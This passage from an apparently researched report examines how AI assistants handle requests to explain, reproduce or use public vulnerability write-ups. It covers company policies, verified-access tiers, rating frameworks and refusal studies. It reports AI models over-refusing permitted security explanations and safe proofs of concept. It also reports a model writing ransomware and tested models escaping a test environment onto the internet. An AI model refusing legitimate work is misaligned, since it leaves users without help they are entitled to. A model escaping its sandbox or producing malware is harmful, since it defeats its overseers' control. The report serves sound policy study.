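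That tradeoff could be worthwhile if each success prevents a major attack, but not if most successes are blocked summaries of public articles, which the attacker can read anyway. A company could use a wide margin near exploit development and a narrow one for explanation, but only if the classifier can tell the two apart. This is hardest when they share a vocabulary, as a write-up and an exploit do.

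The margin makes it hard to predict whether a low-risk request will be allowed. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but also acknowledges blocking "a large fraction", without giving a percentage. It doesn't consider this category highly concerning, and blocks these requests mainly so that fewer high-risk ones get through.

Anthropic says its classifiers are not meant to block requests in the benign category and that any such blocks are likely to be false alarms. Fable's reported refusal to read Palmiotti's blog post may be one of these, depending on what the post contained.

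### The two sets of rules compared

The table applies to an ordinary user with no verified access. "Stated" means the company's published rules address the request fairly directly, and "inferred" means the answer follows from a broader rule or a similar example. The OpenAI column uses the October 2025 wording, and the Anthropic column uses the lists for Fable 5.

| Rung | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
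| 1. Say what it is | Answer (inferred) | Answer for historical flaws (stated); answer for new ones (inferred) |
| 2. Say who is affected | Answer (inferred) | Answer (inferred) |
| 3. Translate or summarize | Answer if the user pastes the text (stated); whether a proof of concept behind a link is restricted (unknown) | Answer for a high-level account (inferred); treatment of a write-up that contains exploit code (unknown) |
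| 4. Explain the cause | Answer without attack steps (inferred) | Answer for historical flaws (stated); treatment of a detailed account of a new one (unknown) |
| 5. Detect and repair | Answer (inferred) | Answer (stated) |
| 6. Reproduce the attack | Give only the harmless part (inferred) | Block (stated) |
| 7. Adapt it to another target | Give only the harmless part (inferred) | Block (stated) |
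| 8. Use it on a live system | Refuse if the act is illicit (stated); treatment of an authorized test (unknown) | Block (stated) |

This report treats the positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Z.ai (the Chinese maker of the open-weight model GLM-5.2) as unknown on every rung, though each company sets its own terms. A user can't assume that another company's assistant has OpenAI's transformation exception or Anthropic's safety margin.

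A written rule is also harder to enforce for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. The maker can put conditions in its licence, but it can't see what people do with their own copies.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably agree about most requests for summary and explanation. They differ more in what the user sees on the sixth rung. OpenAI's approach allows a partial answer, so the administrator with a test server might at least learn how to confirm that the update is installed. Anthropic's classifiers are cruder because they block the whole request.

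### From the written rule to the answer

Companies publish these rules as statements of intent. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI admitted that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the German technology writer Cornelißen (2026) reports that the October 2026 version contains the same admission, and adds that users can find out how closely the models follow the Spec only by using them.

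Part of the difficulty is that training has uneven effects. Linder and colleagues found that a model's refusals can depend on a request's introductory text. Such a model will sometimes refuse a permitted translation and at other times write something the company wanted it to withhold.

The published rules are also incomplete. OpenAI says that the public Spec may leave out details, and that some of its internal policies on dangerous information have to stay confidential because they contain that information. This is reasonable, but it means an outsider can't know exactly how much detail about an exploit OpenAI considers too much.

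Other safeguards can override a permissive rule. OpenAI allows for precautions outside the Spec, such as blocking particular requests, so a request to translate a write-up might satisfy the transformation rule and still fail a separate security check. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can add their own restrictions. A bank's customer-service assistant may decline to discuss Brackenfile because the bank wants it to talk only about banking.

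Anthropic's publications don't fully agree on malware analysis. Its July lists classify malware reverse engineering as benign. But *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, says Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis unless the user has verified access. The page covers several newer models, so the company may have changed its policy. Or the page may describe what users can expect in practice, whereas the July lists described what Anthropic wanted.

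Anthropic confirms on the same page that anyone may use the generally available models to review code for security, repair known problems, sort through security alerts and find flaws in their own source code. Anthropic doesn't mention summaries of published research. These rules are also hard to apply. For example, a classifier usually can't tell whether the code a user wants searched is their own.

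Models are also sometimes too permissive. In April 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models wrote ransomware for a researcher. Written rules therefore don't guarantee that a model will refuse a request or that it will answer one.

The lists may also go out of date. Anthropic said they describe how Fable 5's classifiers are currently intended to behave, and warned that the classifiers might change in response to feedback. For now, users can at least use the lists to tell whether a refusal is an error or a policy. A user has good grounds to report a false alarm if Fable refuses to discuss a ten-year-old vulnerability. But Anthropic intends Fable to refuse to build an exploit, even for the user's own test server, so a user who wants one needs verified access or a different tool.

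## Should the answer depend on who is asking?

An administrator and an intruder can ask for a working Brackenfile exploit in the same words. Some researchers think an assistant should answer both the same way because it can't tell them apart. Others want it to consider the user's purpose and circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity and work of some users and relax safeguards for those who pass.

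### Judging only the content

The main argument for judging only the content is that attackers can hide their purpose. Someone planning a break-in can claim to be a student or give no reason, and Linder and colleagues argue that a company can't reliably work out the truth from the request. The experts who rated requests for the team's scoring framework therefore ignored users' stated intent. The team points out that even an openly malicious introduction doesn't change the technical substance of the request that follows.

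This approach gives a student with no employer the same explanation as a bank's head of security, and neither has to prove their identity. Attackers also have no reason to claim a job they don't have.

The drawback is that some requests are routine from one person and dangerous from another. To keep an exploit from intruders, a company must also refuse administrators. Linder and colleagues accept one indirect clue about intent, which is how often legitimate users make similar requests. They consider it weak because honest people also have unusual tasks.

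### Using purpose and circumstances

Breaking into a server can be legitimate work or a crime, depending on whether the owner agreed to it. The wording of a request can't establish whether the owner agreed, so *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents also inspect the target and weigh what they find together with the user's stated aim. Models commonly refuse a request to hack Wikipedia because they recognise the web address, without examining what is there.

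An agent that inspects the target might recognise a practice machine that a rule based on addresses would miss. But an attacker could disguise a real target as a practice one, and contacting someone else's server to inspect it is an early step in many attacks. Inspection also doesn't help when a user pastes in a write-up and asks what it means, because there is no target to inspect.

When the assistant has little except the user's word, a claim of authorization can be a reason for more suspicion, even if most people who make it are honest. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 users are attackers, and 60 of them say they have authorization, as do 1,980 of the 9,900 honest users. Attackers then make up 2.9% of the people who make the claim, compared with 1% of all users. If both groups made the claim at the same rate, the assistant could learn nothing from it. A pattern like the one in the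 example could explain why the models that Campbell and colleagues tested were more likely to refuse students who mentioned permission.

A stated bad purpose is better evidence of intent than a stated good one, because few people gain by falsely claiming to be malicious. OpenAI's Model Spec allows an assistant to refuse a request it would otherwise answer if the user states a bad purpose, and Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" even for its most trusted users. These rules stop only attackers careless enough to reveal their plans.

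### Checking identity

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a company needs evidence a user can't simply make up, such as an identity document, a university affiliation or a professional certificate. In the paper's main example, from biology, a question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise might be harmless or harmful, depending on who asks it and why.

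In Wybitul's design, a company sorts sensitive answers into categories and chooses a check for each. Basic knowledge requires no check, a moderately risky category requires proof of identity, and the riskiest requires a certificate. When the model starts to answer, the system identifies the category and looks up whether the user has passed its check. If the user hasn't, the system can refuse and tell them which check to complete. In doubtful cases, it can instead answer and keep a closer record. Wybitul puts the cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user.

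Wybitul expects two benefits. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. Attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces would also need real credentials to get some of the pieces. But the second benefit requires the company to put checks on answers it now gives to everyone, which takes honest users' time and reduces their privacy. Wybitul did not build or test the system.

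A company can check the intended use as well as the person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends first deciding which uses justify access to a dual-use capability, then checking whether the applicant's use is one of them.

An assistant can both check identity and judge content. Wybitul has to judge content to sort the answers into categories, and Linder and colleagues suggest that their ratings could help companies set different policies for different levels of verification. The harder disagreement is about which requests should get answers that depend on who is asking.

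### How OpenAI's programme works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could lead to a repair or an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant for attackers had made honest work harder, and offered to reduce those restrictions for users it trusted.

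By May the programme had two levels above ordinary access. Approved defenders could use GPT-5.5 with classifiers blocking fewer of their requests, for work such as analysing malware and writing detection rules. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive.

In August OpenAI introduced two new tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved users general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that normally screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. The model may still refuse because of its own training.
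- **Daybreak Red** adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is for authorized research into vulnerabilities, testing exploits and testing systems.

Individuals and organisations can apply for both. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal statements from them. A help page from June, written for the earlier levels, says OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security for others. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model.

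### The demonstration with the React flaw

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how, in May, the answer varied with the user's level of access. In its example, a user linked to the CVE record and the official notice for the December 2025 React flaw and asked for a documented proof of concept.

With ordinary access, either a safeguard would flag the conversation and suggest applying for Trusted Access, or the model would decline to write the exploit but offer defensive help. That help could be a check for affected versions, rules for finding attacks in logs, or a document explaining the flaw's impact and how to fix it. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, and documented how to protect against it.

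The user then asked for a test against a live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and broke into the machine, which was a test server.

In these examples, verification mattered only from the sixth rung of the ladder up. Anyone could get an explanation of the flaw unless a safeguard blocked the whole conversation. But OpenAI chose the examples to illustrate its policy, so they can't show how often the models behave this way.

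The React flaw is also an odd example of why access to exploits should be restricted. Working proofs of concept had been public for five months, so a competent attacker lost almost nothing when the default model declined. A beginner may have lost more, because the approved user got a tidy version with instructions and a place to practise.

### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete a set of advanced security requests, involving tasks such as combining several exploits, getting past a login and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

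| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself still refused. Nearly all of the increase came from the specially trained models.

We can learn little about summaries from these figures, because OpenAI designed the test around requests for attacks. An assistant that explained every public write-up and refused every request for an exploit would score close to zero. Sol may therefore answer far more than 1.5% of security questions, and Daybreak Blue may still be useful to someone who analyses malware, despite the small gain in score. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of requests or said how many there were.

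A more permissive model isn't necessarily better at explaining things, either. In another OpenAI test, models had to find vulnerabilities and write reports about them. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, and OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), the new version combines the original program with Project Glasswing. Glasswing had given organizations that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for security work.

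| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | Organisations authorized to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| What it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
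| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks for evidence such as professional certificates, a recent CVE credit or an edited test report, depending on the applicant. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier.

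Anthropic requires data retention, meaning that it stores members' requests and answers to look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

Approval doesn't remove every limit. In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, and it warns that approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

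### Gatekeeping and exclusion

Under verified access, an AI company decides who counts as a defender. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a closed model's value for defence depends on the vendor's private decisions about who gets it. The paper treats verified access as a middle way between a closed model and one anybody can use.

The middle way still gives the vendor a lot of discretion. Anthropic lists reasons it might reject an organisation, including the nature of its work, the laws where it operates and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The company can also withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

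Large firms may also get better terms. OpenAI's June help page barred approved users from passing their access on to customers. But in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* relayed a report that five large companies, including Accenture and IBM, could build the models into products and services for their customers.

Students and independent researchers have a harder time proving their credentials. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for the Defense tier, so a student who wants help building an exploit for a ten-year-old flaw on a home computer can't apply for the Red Team tier. Claims Journal says Defense is open to researchers with "a record of reported vulnerabilities". Anthropic's current help page doesn't list such a record as a requirement, but Anthropic does ask applicants to describe their security work, and a beginner may have none. The programme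 also requires a paid plan.

The same problem arises outside security. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) concerns only its own customers, but Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. In eight or nine of them, the public terms gave no clear way to use the award without an institution. That count includes unclear cases, so some of these programmes may be more open in practice.

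Supporters of verified access can answer that the realistic alternative is often to refuse everyone. OpenAI accepts individuals in both Daybreak tiers, and AppSec Santa's sole author got Anthropic's approval in an afternoon. Companies can also subsidise people who would otherwise miss out. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cheaper access, training and support for those who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). That may help a hospital or a water company, but it is less likely to reach a student.

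Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied how independent researchers responded in the early months of Project Glasswing, when 13 large US organisations had access to Mythos and the researchers did not. Those who had previously worked only on the 13 organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports about other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier number. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so exclusion changed where they worked but didn't drive them out of the field. The study doesn't cover newcomers who might have given up before reporting anything.

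### Privacy, stolen accounts and misuse

Verification connects a person's name to what they ask, which can be sensitive. For example, an administrator who asks about a flaw may reveal that their company runs the vulnerable software. Wybitul recognises the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and ways of analysing usage that protect individuals. Those measures reduce the risk, but an AI company can't investigate suspicious accounts without letting someone see what they did. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review conversations that its automated systems flag.

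Approved accounts are also worth stealing. Criminals already buy stolen access to ordinary hosted models, and an account with fewer safeguards would be worth more to them. Companies have responded with stricter security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. From 15 December, Anthropic's Defense tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. A thief who takes over an approved user's computer may still get in.

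An approved user might still misuse the model. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares verification to the rules that require banks to identify their customers, learn their normal behavior and monitor risky ones more closely. Its author, who obtained ransomware after being approved, thought Anthropic's check in April was not very robust. Anthropic has since added tiers and evidence requirements, but there are no public figures on how many bad applicants the check catches.

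Knowing who a user is can deter misuse and help investigators afterwards, though it doesn't prevent every case. It also doesn't stop an agent from going beyond its instructions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face's responders had. But he added that the controls that matter are in the user's own systems, where administrators can see what an agent does and limit what it can reach.

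### National limits

Some defenders can't apply, no matter where they work or what they have published. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China or Russia, and it excludes companies with majority owners in unsupported regions. Mosk used this rule to estimate Glasswing's effect. Compared with Chinese technology firms, the firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change.

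Those results support restricted access in one respect, since the additional disclosures apparently didn't lead to more attacks. But they also suggest that restricting access creates a security gap between countries. The gap affects people outside China too, because products from excluded firms such as Lenovo and Huawei are used around the world. The estimates are limited because Anthropic chose the participants and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. They also concern a model that finds flaws, not one that explains known ones.

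Governments can also narrow access suddenly, as the US did in June when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. People from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom were among the experts who protested, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). More identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but foreign users such as a British hospital would still have been barred.

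*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need the same abilities that lead governments to restrict a model. It recommends arranging for allied countries' security agencies, incident responders and critical infrastructure operators to keep their access when general access closes. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a government could force a local customer to hand over its access. That concern is much stronger for a model that can break into systems than for one that translates an advisory.

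### Should explaining a public document require verification?

The case against requiring verification is strong for ordinary summaries and explanations. Wybitul's argument that checks don't burden honest users applies only where the company would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's default model already offered to explain the React flaw to anyone, so a check would have made that explanation harder to get. It would also have kept little from attackers, who could read the notice themselves or ask an open-weight model.

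Checks are also too slow for a new flaw. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, while attackers were trying to exploit the React flaw within hours. An administrator who applied that morning could have been hacked before receiving the explanation. Security teams can get approval in advance, but a small charity with one part-time administrator probably won't.

A verified tier might make it easier for a company to block more requests from everyone else, because it can tell blocked users to apply. In its announcement inviting professionals to apply, Anthropic describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". It is unclear whether the programme has led to wider blocks, but if it did, some users would have to show a passport to get answers that didn't require one before.

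The Shai-Hulud case is harder because AppSec Santa's author asked about the worm's own code and got an explanation only after verification. An assistant could explain the published analyses of the worm to anyone and require verification only for details that are missing from those analyses and would help someone build a similar worm.

The number of requests is another possible reason to check who is asking. A student may ask about ten CVEs in an evening, while the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of prompts. A company could ask a user to verify their identity only when their use approaches APT45's volume, so the student wouldn't need to.

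## Where in a request should the line fall?

An assistant that doesn't know who is asking has to decide from the request itself. The crudest rule is a topic ban, such as refusing anything about exploits. Some researchers thought Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to this at release. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quotes Palmiotti's complaint that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related". A topic ban treats every rung of the ladder alike, so an administrator who asks which versions of Brackenfile have the flaw gets the same refusal as an intruder who wants to exploit it.

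A word filter is narrower, but it blocks some harmless requests and misses some dangerous ones. Write-ups are full of words such as "exploit" and "payload". Campbell and colleagues found that these words were associated with more refusals, even when the requests came from students defending a network. Some dangerous requests contain no such words. One example from Linder and colleagues reads like routine maintenance of a hospital's backup power, but its last sentence adds a condition that would delay emergency power unless one particular employee still had an active account. Their experts warned that complying could lead to deaths.

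Models can also learn something like a word filter by accident. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests, and those requests contain harmless phrases too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted such phrases, including ordinary pleas for help, from harmful training requests and gave them to models trained to refuse the original requests. The models often refused the harmless phrases too, but less often as the researchers reworded them to look less like the training examples.

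Companies can make their safeguards more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in tests. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are no weaker than the old ones. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks prevented little harm.

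### The five-part framework

Linder, Segal and their co-authors propose rating the technical content of each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What experts rate | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical |
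| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would contain | Non-expert, apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10), expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people ask for this | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

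A shorter account, Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, reduces every scale to low, moderate and high.

To rate risk, the experts consider how severe the harm could be, how far it could spread, how hard it would be to undo and how likely someone is to notice it in time. An answer's complexity affects both its risk and its benefit. A simple answer adds little for an attacker who could have searched for it, while a sophisticated one might let a less experienced defender do an expert's work.

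The team illustrates the framework with two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists both under the same technique. The experts rated the Windows request low risk, apprentice level and quite common. They rated the Cisco request medium risk, expert level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders. A company could reasonably answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

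Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies in the form of decision trees, rather than combining the ratings into a single score, and recommend none of the three. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under it, an assistant would refuse to review an organisation's DNS settings (which direct traffic to its website and email), because the experts rated that request as medium risk, even though they thought it contributed almost nothing to an attack. The most permissive policy would allow that review. It would also allow a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alarms about traffic to certain addresses, which a thief might want to do before copying files out.

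A company also has to choose which attacks to consider. The same explanation might support a trivial prank or a major break-in, and the team suggests either averaging over the plausible attacks or taking the worst. A company that always assumes the worst case will refuse far more requests for summaries, because almost any explanation of a serious flaw could play some small part in a disaster.

### The evidence for the framework

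The experts wrote sample requests, rated them and looked for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different answers. For each such pair, they changed a definition or added a dimension, and they stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples. The dimensions therefore distinguish the cases these experts thought of. The team did not train a model on the framework or test whether a policy based on it reduces harm.

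We also don't know how consistently other people would apply the ratings. The paper doesn't give the number of experts or requests, or any measure of how much the experts agreed. It reports only minor disagreement about offensive contribution, but calls the frequency ratings "highly subjective" and recommends replacing them with data on what users actually ask. Some examples in its appendix are labelled "primary execution", which isn't one of the defined levels. The paper presents the framework as organised expert judgement, not objective measurement.

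Most of them worked at Irregular, which sells security testing to the companies that would write such policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to find out how people might misuse their models, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions millions of dollars in annual revenue and work with governments, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for part of the framework research. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the company had 50 employees and was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

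Globes also reported that several customers' models had escaped from Irregular's test environment onto the internet, and that Irregular accepted part of the blame. Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. These failures concern how Irregular isolates models, so they are weak evidence about the quality of its ratings. Its commercial interest is more relevant, since a policy that requires expert labelling creates work for its experts. But the framework doesn't favour strict policies over lenient ones, and Irregular's customers have reasons to want both.

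### Weighing benefit against harm

A simple rule underlies the framework: help when the expected benefit to legitimate users exceeds the expected added harm from malicious ones. For one kind of request, this can be written as

(1 − p) × b > p × u × H

- **p** is the share of people making the request who are malicious.
- **b** is the average benefit of the answer to a legitimate user, compared with what they could have found without it.
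- **u** is the uplift, here the increase in a malicious user's chance of carrying out an attack.
- **H** is the average harm of a successful attack, in the same units as b.

Defensive benefit helps estimate b, offensive risk helps estimate H, and offensive contribution and technical complexity together indicate u. The framework does not measure p. Linder and colleagues include the frequency of honest requests but leave the frequency of malicious ones for future work, although they recognise that the ratio between the two may matter more than either number.

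In this invented example, 1% of the people asking are malicious and a successful attack costs its victims $1 million. The last three columns are averages per request.

| Answer | b | u | Benefit | Added harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the cause | $10 | 0.001% | $9.90 | $0.10 | +$9.80 |
| Supply a test that shows whether a server has the flaw | $150 | 0.2% | $148.50 | $20 | +$128.50 |
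| Build a working exploit when none is public | $200 | 5% | $198 | $500 | −$302 |
| Build a working exploit when a good one is already public | $200 | 0.1% | $198 | $10 | +$188 |

The exploit is only slightly more useful to an honest administrator than the test, because most administrators just want to know whether the update worked. If no exploit is public, the test is therefore the better answer. This is the basic argument for partial answers, which can be better than either full help or a refusal.

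The result for the unpublished exploit is sensitive to two figures that nobody knows precisely. Building it would become worthwhile if uplift fell below about 2%, or if fewer than about one in 250 of the people asking were malicious.

Nobody knows p, because attackers who ask ordinary questions look like everyone else. Researchers haven't measured u for explanations, and the studies that count refusals don't measure b. H is especially hard to average because, as Linder and colleagues point out, a small fraction of attacks causes much of the total damage. A company therefore can't calculate its policy from the inequality, but it can work out whether a new fact strengthens or weakens the case for answering, which needs much less information.

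### The ladder, scored for one patched flaw

Suppose Brackenfile's maker released version 6.3 six months ago and most customers have installed it. The Portuguese write-up is still online and includes a short proof of concept that reads one file. The user has no verified access. The author assigned the ratings here as an illustration, without an expert panel.

| Rung | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Defensive benefit | Frequency | Answer |
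|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Say what it is | Almost none | Negligible | Non-expert | Moderate | Extremely common | Full |
| 2. Say who is affected | Almost none | Negligible | Non-expert | Moderate | Extremely common | Full |
| 3. Translate or summarize | Minimal | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite common | Full |
| 4. Explain the cause | Minimal | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite common | Full |
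| 5. Detect and repair | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite common | Full |
| 6. Reproduce the attack | Meaningful | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Occasional | Partial: a test for the flaw |
| 7. Adapt it to another target | Meaningful | High | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite uncommon | Partial: how the rival's developers can check their code |
| 8. Use it on a live system | Full | Medium | Practitioner | Negligible | Extremely rare | Refuse |

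The important change comes at the sixth rung, where the contribution rises from minimal to meaningful. The seventh is riskier because the rival product may have the same mistake without anyone knowing, in which case no fix exists.

Seven of the eight rungs get the same score for defensive benefit, which shows a weakness in that scale. It measures how many kinds of attack an answer protects against, so an answer about a single flaw scores "moderate" whether the flaw is trivial or could expose every file a company owns.

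The next table changes one fact at a time. "Same" means that the answer doesn't change.

| Rung | Fixed only yesterday | No fix yet | In industrial equipment | Ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| 3. Translate or summarize | Same | Leave out working attack details, unless the user pasted them in | Same | Same |
| 4. Explain the cause | Explain what the write-up explains, but don't reconstruct the rest | General terms only | Same | Same |
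| 5. Detect and repair | Same | Temporary protection instead of repair | Same | Same |
| 6. Reproduce the attack | Same | Advice on protection only | Advice on repair only | Full |
| 7 and 8 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Attackers gain more from help when a fix is only a day old, but that is also when administrators most need an explanation, so refusing to explain would be a mistake. The assistant should only avoid working out an attack that the researcher chose not to publish. Irregular drew a similar distinction in 2024, suggesting that a reasonable policy might be to refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older ones already fixed on most systems.

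If there is no fix, every Brackenfile server has the flaw, so an administrator would learn nothing new by testing for it. A useful answer explains how to shield the server, perhaps by blocking the older page. It still needs to describe the cause in general terms, because the administrator has to know which page is at fault to block the right one.

If the same flaw were in equipment that runs a factory or a water plant, a successful attack could injure people. The answer to the sixth rung changes because the harm is greater and because even a test can disrupt some older controllers. The assistant can still explain the flaw because an explanation gives an attacker so little uplift. With the invented figures above, an attack would have to do about a hundred times as much harm before explaining the cause stopped being worthwhile. An attack on a water supply might well do that much harm, but the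 attacker would also need specialised knowledge that a short explanation doesn't provide, so the uplift would probably be smaller too.

Ten years after the fix for the Brackenfile flaw, attackers have long had reliable tools for exploiting it, and few vulnerable servers remain. The people still asking about it probably include students. But its age doesn't make the seventh rung safe, because the rival's version of the mistake could still be undiscovered.

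### When the proof of concept is the attack

The sixth rung covers a wide range of requests, because a proof of concept reveals much more for some flaws than for others. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CVE-2016-5399, a ten-year-old flaw in PHP. An analysis explains that PHP handled certain errors badly and could write data outside the memory set aside for it. A proof of concept can make PHP crash under a testing tool, which shows that the flaw is real but gives an attacker no control. A public exploit for the same flaw takes over the server.

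Anyone who demonstrates the Brackenfile flaw by reading a private file has already carried out the attack. A rule that allows proofs of concept and forbids exploits would therefore work for the PHP flaw but not for this one.

Saebo and colleagues score proofs of concept by how much work remains before someone could use them in an attack. Code that scores 1 only triggers the flaw, and code that scores 2 has a limited effect. Code that scores 3 gives the attacker a powerful, reusable technique, and code that scores 4 achieves the attacker's goal or needs only trivial changes to do so. The team treats scores of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky.

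The scale was tested by having two open-weight models write exploits with and without a finished proof of concept. On the 27 tasks at score 4, the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 and the other's from 21 to 26. On the 24 tasks at score 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18. At score 1, neither model succeeded even with the proof of concept. The test covered only 76 tasks, but the results support drawing the line by how much work remains rather than by what people call the code.

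Experts find the scale hard to apply. Three of them scored each proof of concept, and any two gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. They agreed 82.4% of the time on whether the proof of concept was safe or risky. If an AI company used this line, two of its own experts would still disagree about roughly one case in six.

Most of the hosted models in the study did not distinguish safer requests from riskier ones. Five of seven refused every request for a proof of concept, including 157 that the experts had scored as safe. Opus 4.8 refused safer requests more often than riskier ones (93.0% versus 75.8%). The three open-weight models almost never refused.

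Except for those that refused almost nothing, all the models were more willing to analyse flaws than to demonstrate them. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of 430 requests to find and explain a flaw in supplied code, while Opus 5.5 refused about half. These requests require more of the model than a summary does, because it has to find the flaw without a description. An ordinary explanation of a public write-up should therefore be easier to allow.

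### How safe completion works

OpenAI's 2025 paper on safe completion describes how the company trains models to give partial answers. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. The company's o3 model fully answered one question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a reworded request for the same information. GPT-5, trained with the new method, answered the first question without giving the technical values. It directed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

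The training has two stages. The model first studies sample answers written with OpenAI's safety policy in view, and learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that suggests an alternative. It then practises, and a scoring system rewards each answer according to

r = h × s

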